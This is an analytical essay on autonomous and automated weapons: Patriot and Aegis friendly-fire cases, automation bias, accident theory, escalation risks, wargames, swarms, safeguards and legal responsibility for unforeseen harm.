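After the Tornado's loss, American commanders wanted targets checked again before a Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could select a target but could not attack it until somebody made a launcher ready.

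On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In that mode, the order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. An interceptor flew towards the false track, found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and shot it down, killing the pilot.

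The Patriot system showed a missile, and the officer believed that it might be real and that he still had a decision to make. He could have stopped the attack after the launch, but Bode and Watts report that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an attack. An army board thought there had been enough evidence to end the engagement and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an American aircraft.

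The commanders had added a human decision without making sure that the officer making it would know its effect. Their safeguard would have worked if the officer had remembered which mode the batteries were in, but he had to remember this while he thought a missile was coming.

The US Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley points out that they often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission first.

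### Vigilance and trust

In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do this. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, they are slow to notice it and must then work out what is going on before they can decide whether to intervene.

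He also rejects the idea that automation allows an army to use less skilled people. An operator who steps in only when the machine fails needs to understand it unusually well, but gets little practice because the machine does the ordinary work. After 1991 the army instead gave Patriot crews less training and experience. Its courses concentrated on drills that qualified soldiers to join a crew. A 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training made the decision in the Tornado case, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018).

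How much a crew should trust a system depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles it encounters. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy missiles pass a battery whose software recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in 100 for a missile. It reports 20 missiles, ten of which are friendly aircraft. If 1,000 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft pass instead, it reports 1,001 missiles and is wrong only once. A crew that learned to trust the software in the second case would make a serious mistake by trusting it as much in the first.

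Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the army would run into problems. He therefore has some interest in showing he was right, but the British inquiry reached a similar conclusion about training. The army has since added oversight of decisions to fire, and it teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short and that soldiers left the job before they had mastered it. He is no longer sure what adequate training for such work would be.

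Since the late 1980s, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire. In Hawley's experience, developers and users consider this requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

### Twenty-eight systems

Bode and Watts looked for the same problems beyond the United States. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used. Eleven are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded how the makers had upgraded each system, what it could do automatically, how fast it could respond and how many targets it could handle at once. They relied on public sources such as manufacturers' advertising, government fact sheets and press reports.

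The catalogue suggests that operators lost their tasks gradually, over successive upgrades. Several close-in weapons reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to firing. Russia's S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten seconds, and can engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts combined the catalogue with studies of accidents and concluded that operators often don't understand how the system reaches its decisions, aren't aware of the situation around them, and don't have time to question what the system proposes.

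The evidence about time is weaker than it looks, because six seconds is how fast the machine can fire, and people may have much longer than that. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had one. When a missile appears close to a ship, though, people may have little more than six seconds.

There is stronger evidence that crews lacked awareness of the situation around them. Besides the American cases, Bode and Watts studied the shooting down of two other airliners. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. According to Iranian officials, the operator had been warned of cruise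 missiles, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Outsiders do not know whether either weapon was in an automatic mode. But in both cases, as with the Tornado, the crew could not see the wider air traffic, which would have helped them recognise a harmless aircraft.

Bode and Watts chose cases in which supervision failed, so their study cannot show how often it fails. When an operator correctly stops an attack, there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry. Bode and Watts also acknowledge that public sources omit the rules under which crews use these weapons and some of the weapons' capabilities.

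Their broadest claim is that long use of air defences has created an unspoken norm among states that a very small human role is appropriate. The gradual upgrades fit this claim. The American response in 2003 fits it less well, because the air force took authority away from Patriot units, and Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. A military may accept a small human role only until an accident makes the danger obvious.

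### Aegis and Patriot crews

In *Army of None*, Scharre contrasts American Aegis crews, who see the system's settings for different threats as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, with Patriot crews before 2003, who had learned to trust the machine. In his account of the accidents, the Patriot crews relied too much on automation, while more automation might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*.

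The comparison suggests that automation does not determine how people supervise it, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to show how much an organisation's culture matters. Aegis crews work together on a ship, usually with more space around them, and their system offers many settings. Hawley complains that the Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, so its crews had fewer choices to build good habits around.

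The timing of Scharre's observations also complicates the contrast between the navy and the army. He observed the Aegis community long after the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Someone comparing the two services in 1989 might have praised the army. Good habits did not rule out later mistakes either. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

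A better test would compare crews that use the same system. Germany, the Netherlands, Israel, Japan and South Korea also operate the Patriot. If their crews faced identical simulated attacks, with the same software and equally long training, differences in how often they questioned the computer would be much better evidence that culture affects crews' behaviour.

### Decisions made before the crew arrived

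Ding argues that both sides of this comparison start too late, because many errors blamed on operators began years earlier, when officials and contractors designed the software. Developers usually followed a "waterfall" process, fixing the requirements first, then designing, building and testing the system. Operators mostly gave their opinions near the end, when changes were expensive.

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted its display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had used earlier systems of this kind in the Vietnam War. His bosses disagreed, so Aegis operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and do the subtraction themselves during combat. The arithmetic was easy, but they had to remember the earlier altitude and be sure that both figures belonged to the same aircraft. Jaffe recalls that the navy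 discussed the software requirements with the engineers in a single meeting of a few hours.

Hindsight may have influenced Jaffe's memories. Ding has better evidence in a report from Congress's audit office, which appeared three weeks after the disaster but drew on interviews from before it. The auditors found that the tests of Aegis had been unrealistic because crews could guess roughly when a test threat would come and from which direction. The Pentagon's report on the shootdown mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

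The Patriot's problems were also known. Its system for telling friends from enemies had performed badly in training exercises. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Testers had found that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

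Ding contrasts his explanation with normal accident theory, which expects surprising failures in complex systems, and with the theory that well-run organisations can prevent them. His explanation works best for faults that somebody had already noticed. The F/A-18 case fits it less well because, as he accepts, a false track created by several radars would have been hard to discover during development.

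Ding's positive example is also weak evidence about weapons. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software team that developed its programs through repeated trials with users, repaired a flight-planning tool within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but planning flights is different from identifying a missile in a minute. All of Ding's cases are also American. A design flaw does not fully excuse a crew, but officials habitually start inquiries with the crew, which makes it easy to miss these flaws. The Aegis display, for example, did not show a climb rate, and retraining operators would not have fixed that.

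### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can change one thing at a time, unlike accidents, which have many causes at once. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was.

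People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an operator's judgment worse, which is worrying given Hawley's complaint about short courses.

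But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. They also did not have to stay alert for hours before the aircraft appeared. Soldiers might do better because of their training, or worse if they were trained to trust the machine.

Trials with Patriot crews are closer to the real job, though they are not controlled experiments. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the army tested new software, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met a situation they had not practised. Human supervision should be most useful in such situations, because the machine's designers may not have foreseen them either.

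### Attacks that people could not stop alone

Defenders of these weapons can argue that accident reports leave out the people the weapons saved. In 2003 the Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. A Defense Science Board task force called the Patriot's performance a "substantial success", Fox News reported. But the task force also thought the Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews.

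The nine missiles and two friendly aircraft add up to 11 engagements, matching Hawley's total, so 18 percent of the engagements were attacks on friendly aircraft. (Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents because he includes an American F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to. Its pilot fired at the battery first.) Whether stopping the nine missiles justified the attacks on friendly aircraft depends on what the missiles would have hit, which nobody can know.

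More recent attacks have been larger or have come closer to their targets. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night, and Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent of them. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, according to American officials. At 250 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in a little over six seconds, which is too little time for a crew to aim a gun by hand.

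These successes show that people need machines to track and hit such targets. They are weaker evidence that the machine must also decide to fire, because public accounts rarely reveal which mode the crew was using, and fighter pilots shot down many of the Iranian drones. The case for automatic firing depends on how many missiles are coming and how quickly an operator can check them. If 12 missiles will arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, she can check only six. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such a saturation attack requires a highly automated defence, and that a crew who trust the machine too little could also lose the battle.

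Aegis crews can use different settings for different threats, but this does not remove the danger. The Patriot batteries that destroyed the F/A-18 were in automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, yet they fired at a missile that did not exist and hit the aircraft.

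## Accidents, mass failure and escalation

Shooting down one friendly aircraft is a disaster, but it seldom changes the course of a war. Scharre argues that autonomous weapons could fail on a much larger scale, and that their risk therefore differs in kind from that of weapons that wait for approval. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex weapons will sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted.
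2. A failing weapon that does not wait for approval can keep attacking until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition.
3. Identical weapons run the same software, so one flaw can make many of them fail together.
4. In war, the enemy looks for such flaws, and the enemy's own weapons may react before anyone can step in.
5. Therefore one failure of an autonomous weapon can do far more harm than one failure of a similar weapon that waits for approval, even if the autonomous weapon fails less often.

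### Normal accidents

The first premise draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and because they are "tightly coupled", meaning a fault spreads from one part to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

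His main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, which blocked their water, and a repair tag for another system hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was ordinary, but together they made it almost impossible for the operators to understand what was happening in the plant.

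The 2003 Patriot attack on an American F/A-18 followed a similar pattern, since radar interference, a forgotten automatic mode and an order to get ready would each have done little harm alone.

Scharre concludes that such failures are inevitable over a long enough time. The same is true of anything with a constant chance of happening, so the length of time matters. If a weapon fails once in 100,000 uses and an army uses it 1,000 times a year, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 percent after about 69 years. At 100,000 uses a year, it takes about eight months. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly aircraft may have come within view of Patriot batteries millions of times, so Scharre reckons that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack at each encounter could mean hundreds of attacks on friendly aircraft.

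People within the same organisation can also disagree about how likely a failure is. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers' estimate was probably closer to the true risk.

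### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Other researchers have replied to Perrow by studying "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous equipment with very few accidents. These organisations train their people thoroughly, stay alert to possible failures and learn from near misses.

Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine force. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on submarines' design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost only one more, the USS Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines are complex, and a leak at depth leaves little time to respond, so the navy's record is good evidence that accidents in such systems can become very rare.

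It is less clear that an army could do the same with autonomous weapons in war. Submarine crews practise constantly in peacetime, under conditions close to those of a real patrol. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, and its crew may never have seen one fail. A long war can provide more practice, as it has for Ukraine's drone units, but the enemy also learns. The water pressure on a submarine's hull doesn't change from year to year, but an enemy who finds that a certain decoy confuses a munition will use more decoys.

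People must also report mistakes if others are to learn from them. Armies keep the details of their weapons secret, and a crew that expects a reprimand has a reason to stay quiet. Even procedures for handling nuclear weapons can become lax. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear weapons between two bases by mistake, and nobody noticed until the next day.

Scharre doubts that every military could apply SUBSAFE's standards to every autonomous weapon, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Some of the method could still apply to these weapons, because SUBSAFE's checks take place before a submarine goes to sea. Engineers could test a munition's fuel limit or self-destruct timer thousands of times in peacetime, and these parts should work much the same way in war. They would limit how long a targeting error lasted, but would not prevent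 it.

### A homing missile and a loitering munition

The damage a failing weapon can do depends on its warhead, its surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how soon someone can intervene. Scharre's example of two radar-hunting weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, shows how much range and time matter, even if both use the same targeting software.

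Suppose this software mistakes civilian radars for military ones. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen, so the mistake matters only if a civilian radar comes into its narrow view during that time. A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is much more likely to find a civilian radar.

The difference grows if an army launches several weapons, say one every five minutes. Each HARM finishes its flight before the next one leaves, so an operator who learns of the first mistake at once can stop before launching another. The first Harpy might search for two and a half hours before it attacks, and by then the army could have launched about 30 more, which it may be unable to recall. Each Harpy can still make only one wrong attack, because the attack destroys it.

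A reusable autonomous drone would not have that limit. Scharre imagines one that carries several missiles and stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours. If its software failed, it could attack the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. If the drone had to send its operator a picture for approval before each attack, it could attack a wrong target only if the operator approved it.

A reusable drone can also patrol before a war has begun. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because nobody can get it back. But a commander may send a reusable drone towards a tense border hoping that it will return without firing. If the drone is armed and can attack without human approval, its software might start the war by firing.

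### One flaw in many weapons

Suppose a weapon makes six wrong attacks a minute and its operator corrects it after two minutes. It will have made 12 wrong attacks, and 50 copies that have the same flaw and fail together will have made 600. If each attack needs approval, an alert operator who sees that the first was wrong can refuse to approve more.

These figures assume that the operator notices the failure within two minutes. If that takes ten minutes, the 50 copies make 3,000 wrong attacks. The figures also assume that each copy has enough ammunition and targets. With only eight shots each, the copies would stop at 400 attacks. All 50 must also meet the conditions that trigger the flaw, and the correction must reach them all at once. Some wrong attacks could also occur with human approval. If 50 operators work separately, each could approve one wrong attack before learning of the problem,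 for a total of 50. Operators who approve by reflex could allow many more.

A fleet of autonomous weapons that can make 600 wrong attacks in two minutes does not necessarily do more harm over time than weapons that wait for approval. Suppose 50 weapons that wait for approval each have a 1 percent chance of making one wrong attack on any day. Together they average one every two days, or about 600 in 1,200 days. If 50 autonomous weapons fail together once in 1,200 days and make 600 wrong attacks when they do, the total is the same. But the army whose weapons wait for approval can learn from frequent small mistakes, while the army with autonomous weapons might see no wrong attacks for three years and then 600 in two minutes. If those 600 attacks land across a border, they could also start a war that 600 separate mistakes would not.

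Scharre thinks soldiers are less likely than autonomous weapons to all fail in the same way at the same moment, because people make different mistakes. He is right about mistakes caused by a soldier's own eyesight or nerves, but bad intelligence, a mistaken order or poor training can mislead many soldiers at once. Even then, a soldier who sees that a supposed missile site is a school can refuse to fire and warn others. An enemy who hacks or tricks one autonomous weapon may be able to turn every copy of it against its owners, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

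### Two automated forces

Weapons can also cause a disaster together without any of them being faulty. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, Sharkey recalls two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices based on each other's. In April 2011, whenever one raised its price for a book about flies, so did the other, and within a week one seller was asking more than $23 million for a book that usually sold for about $50.

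Two armies could create the same kind of loop. Suppose Red sends *a* drones for every Blue drone it detects, and Blue sends *b* drones for every Red one. After each full exchange, the number of drones changes by a factor of *a* × *b*. If Red sends 1.2 for each and Blue sends 0.8, the factor is 0.96, and the confrontation slowly fades. If Blue instead matches Red one for one, the factor is 1.2, and ten drones become about 62 after ten exchanges. Even a policy that seems as moderate as matching the other side can therefore turn a shrinking confrontation into a growing one. Red cannot predict whether the confrontation will shrink or grow, because Blue keeps *b* secret.

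Both armies' weapons would be following their users' instructions, but if both governments hoped to avoid a war, neither would be getting what it wanted. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in general, not only over weapons, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a government that controls its drones can still lose control of the crisis through late information, feedback loops or too little time to react, even if no machine takes control for itself.

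People who fear a "flash war" often compare it with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. According to the first official report, a program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Later investigators disputed this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined.

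The crash shows that automated competitors can make a sudden change worse before people understand it, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is in war. Trading programs deal with each other all day, whereas the weapons of two hostile states may rarely meet. Drones and tanks also take minutes or hours to cover ground and eventually run out of fuel and ammunition, so people may have more time to react than traders did. In other ways war would be worse, because share prices largely recovered that day and deaths cannot be reversed. Regulators can also halt a stock market, but nobody has the same power over a war between two states.

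Some Chinese scholars call combat too fast for people to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". CNAS (2021) warns that people could then lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, adds that a state might strike first because it fears losing its forces too quickly to respond. He also worries that if one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opening might respond by advancing.

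Laird's other example is an imagined war in the Baltic around 2030. NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, to help drive out an invading Russian force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the networks under attack, so leaders in Moscow might think NATO was trying to disarm them, and might use their nuclear weapons while they still could. Piloted aircraft would create this danger too, but Laird expects swarms to be more effective and therefore more frightening.

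### RAND's wargame

Nobody has observed a war between two largely autonomous forces, so the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game set in a future crisis in which China faces the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four countries have AI and autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a detailed account of how the game unfolded.

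The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. American and Japanese warships then held an exercise with their missile defences in fully automatic mode, and China only watched. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand why, and the blockade failed.

China then used submarines and drones to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that the Americans and Japanese had sent to hunt its submarines. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

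In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". She said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND reports that the autonomous systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

The sequence of events suggests that misunderstanding and the apparent safety of attacking uncrewed machines mattered at least as much as speed. People on the American and Japanese side chose to sink the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable. The Americans had failed to understand the single-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was fairly safe because nobody would die. This was only one game, with no real autonomous forces, and other players might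 have chosen differently.

RAND's researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in danger, and most likely when those roles are reversed. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the more cautious side also lost the initiative, and a government that copied its approach would have to accept that disadvantage.

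More recent games have used language models, the software behind chatbots, as players. These games provide evidence about the advice such software might give commanders, but little about munitions that search for radars. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) described a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. Earlier research had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, but in the first version of their game the states staged nuclear demonstrations without going to war. A commander would therefore be unwise to assume that such an adviser is always aggressive or always cautious.

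### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some people fear that cheap drones could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation account describes "strategic swarms", huge numbers of drones that could have a similar strategic effect. The argument is mainly that drones that choose their own targets reduce the number of people needed for an attack. If a pilot can carry out ten attacks a day, 10,000 attacks in one day need 1,000 trained and willing pilots. Sharkey points out that one person could launch hundreds or even thousands of autonomous drones. Preparing them would still take a crew, but far fewer people would have to agree to the attack, keep it secret and go through with it.

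Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 small drones at a crowded city and one in five kills somebody. About 2,000 people would die, fewer than in the attacks of 11 September 2001. To kill 70,000 people, a common estimate of the immediate deaths at Hiroshima, the attacker would need 350,000 drones. A large state might be able to build that many, but it would struggle to launch them together, and many people would go indoors once the attack began. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a swarm might be able to spare buildings and pick out particular kinds of people, which might make it more attractive to someone who wanted to kill one group.

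Real attacks provide only partial evidence. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi Arabia's air defences and halved its output of oil and gas. The drones were probably flying to coordinates people had chosen in advance. The attack shows that a few drones can have a strategic effect, but it did not require autonomy or mass killing. Israel and its allies said they stopped almost all of a much larger Iranian attack in 2024, but those drones and missiles had to travel a long way. Small drones launched from trucks inside a city would give defenders much less time.

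Scharre doubts that armies would have much use for autonomous weapons that target people. Attackers on foot are slow enough for an operator to approve each shot, and where the enemy jams communications, the most valuable targets are usually radars, missile launchers and aircraft. These are good reasons for an army, but they would not matter to somebody planning a massacre, and manufacturers already sell munitions for attacking people. The claim that swarms could carry out very large massacres is therefore plausible, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker.

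### How machines could give people more time

Autonomy may also reduce the pressure to fire first. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado believed they had about a minute to live. If the battery had been uncrewed and its operators far away, they could have waited and risked losing only equipment.

A fast automatic defence can also give people more time to decide whether to fire. Suppose an aircraft flies towards a ship at 250 metres per second. If the crew needs a minute to aim and fire by hand, it must start when the aircraft is 15 kilometres away. If an automatic gun needs six seconds, the captain can wait until the aircraft is 1.5 kilometres away and use the extra 54 seconds to find out whether it is an airliner. This works only if he trusts the gun and if the aircraft has to come close to do harm, since one with long-range missiles could fire them much earlier.

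These arguments support automatic defences more than automatic attacks. A gun that can only reach objects near its own ship does not threaten another country's forces, but a fast swarm that can destroy a country's airfields gives that country a reason to strike first. If governments care less about losing machines than people, they may feel freer to send machines into dangerous places or to shoot at the other side's, as happened in RAND's game.

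### Circuit breakers

After the 2010 crash, American regulators expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which pause trading when prices fall too fast. They paused trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre thinks a person who approves each attack can act as a circuit breaker for a weapon, by keeping one mistake from leading automatically to the next. The American C-RAM, which protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, combines human approval with an automatic safeguard. Its software marks a zone around each friendly aircraft where the weapon must not fire, and an operator then checks every target.

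The best-known example of a person stopping such a mistake is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983 a warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Sharkey says an autonomous system would have fired, but that depends on its rules. Designers who had anticipated the problem could have required more than five missiles, whereas Petrov could respond correctly even if nobody had anticipated it. But people do not always stop a mistake. The captain of the USS Vincennes had four minutes to recognise an airliner, and he ordered it shot down.

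Designers can build breakers into the weapon as well. If each of the 50 weapons in the earlier example had to stop after three attacks until someone checked the results, they would make 150 wrong attacks instead of 600. But an enemy could send three decoys, wait for the weapon to stop and then send the real attack. A ship under missile attack might not survive the pause, but a pause is usually acceptable for a munition hunting radars on land.

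The weapon also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three such rules. Under a "fail-safe" rule, the weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. Under a "fail-dangerous" rule, it may also defend itself, and under a "fail-deadly" rule, it may look for new targets. A fail-deadly rule keeps the weapon useful under jamming, but of the three it gives the weapon the most freedom while nobody can correct it.

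One side can sometimes stop an escalation without an agreement. If Red never sends more than 20 drones without a general's order, and Blue only matches what it sees, the confrontation stops growing at 20 drones on each side. Red's general then has time to call Blue and ask what is happening. If Blue is really attacking with 200, the limit leaves Red badly outnumbered until the general lifts it. Red can therefore accept the limit only if its forces can survive the first few minutes.

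## Responsibility, law and proposals to prohibit unpredictable weapons

A limit of 20 drones reduces the harm that a mistake can do, but it does not settle who should answer for the mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with some autonomous weapons nobody could. He imagined an aircraft, directed by advanced software, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

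1. An army can fight justly only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers, because they could not predict or control what the weapon would choose, and they may have warned the buyer about this.
3. We cannot fairly blame the commander, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. We cannot blame the weapon, because punishment means nothing to a machine that cannot suffer.
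5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, had called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. It arises when a machine causes wrongful harm for which we cannot fairly hold any person responsible. Sparrow compares his imagined weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility.

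Few people dispute that a machine cannot be held responsible. At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, Russia proposed wording that neither responsibility nor accountability could be transferred to machines. The American delegation had no clear objection but wanted time to consider what "accountable" meant, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript. But stating that people remain responsible does not specify who is responsible in a particular case.

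### Blame for a harm that nobody foresaw

Sparrow's premise about the commander is the weakest. Suppose an officer has a munition that its makers have tested only in the desert. She launches it over a town, where it attacks an ambulance because the software mistakes the vehicle's roof equipment for a missile launcher. She could not have foreseen that particular mistake, but she knew that nobody had tested the munition in a town. We can blame her for launching it, just as we blame a driver for shutting his eyes even though he cannot foresee whom he will hit.

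Sparrow considers a similar reply, that an officer accepts the risk of a weapon going astray when she orders its use, as she does with long-range artillery. He answers that holding her responsible becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous, because her orders determine less of what it does. That may be right about a machine that weighs the burden of keeping prisoners, but it is much less persuasive about a loitering munition, which has no purposes of its own and attacks whatever its software matches to a profile.

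Who is at fault depends on the details of the example. If the manufacturer had seen the error in trials and hidden it, it would bear most of the blame. If the munition had passed thousands of varied trials in towns, and the officer had confined it to one street for ten minutes, perhaps nobody would be at fault. The same is true when a fin snaps on an ordinary missile and the missile falls on a house. If justice required a culpable person for every such death, armies could hardly use any weapons. Sparrow's first premise is therefore too strong unless it covers only deaths that result from somebody's wrongdoing.

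Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each did something slightly wrong. A tester skipped the trials in towns, a buyer accepted the test report without asking about the missing trials, and the officer assumed that a weapon in service must be ready for use. None of these lapses seems bad enough to make any one person answerable for the deaths. This gap in responsibility existed before autonomous weapons. For example, 130 errors contributed to the shooting down of American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. But complex software adds people to the chain and makes it harder to reconstruct what each contributed.

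Criminal law leaves another gap, because a person can be morally to blame without being guilty of a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Commanders can also be liable under it if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes, but a munition cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, held in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

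This gap in responsibility can also arise without autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people but did not treat the attack as a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. States could narrow the gap by making it a crime to use a weapon recklessly, including without adequate grounds for predicting its effects.

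A state can also pay for harm when nobody is guilty of a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states be liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. This would compensate victims and give governments a reason to test weapons properly. It would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be held responsible for the death, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

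An autonomous weapon can therefore do something unforeseen without creating a responsibility gap. But blaming an officer for launching a weapon she could not predict makes sense only if she had a duty to predict its effects.

### What a commander must predict

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, imposes such a duty through three rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises them as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions to protect them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rules most fully. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though most states regard the basic rules as binding on everyone.

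*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. It also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. An officer who releases a munition over a province therefore has to know both that it usually recognises radars and what else in the province it might mistake for one. The protocol also forbids bombarding several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target, which makes it harder to justify a long search through a town as one attack.

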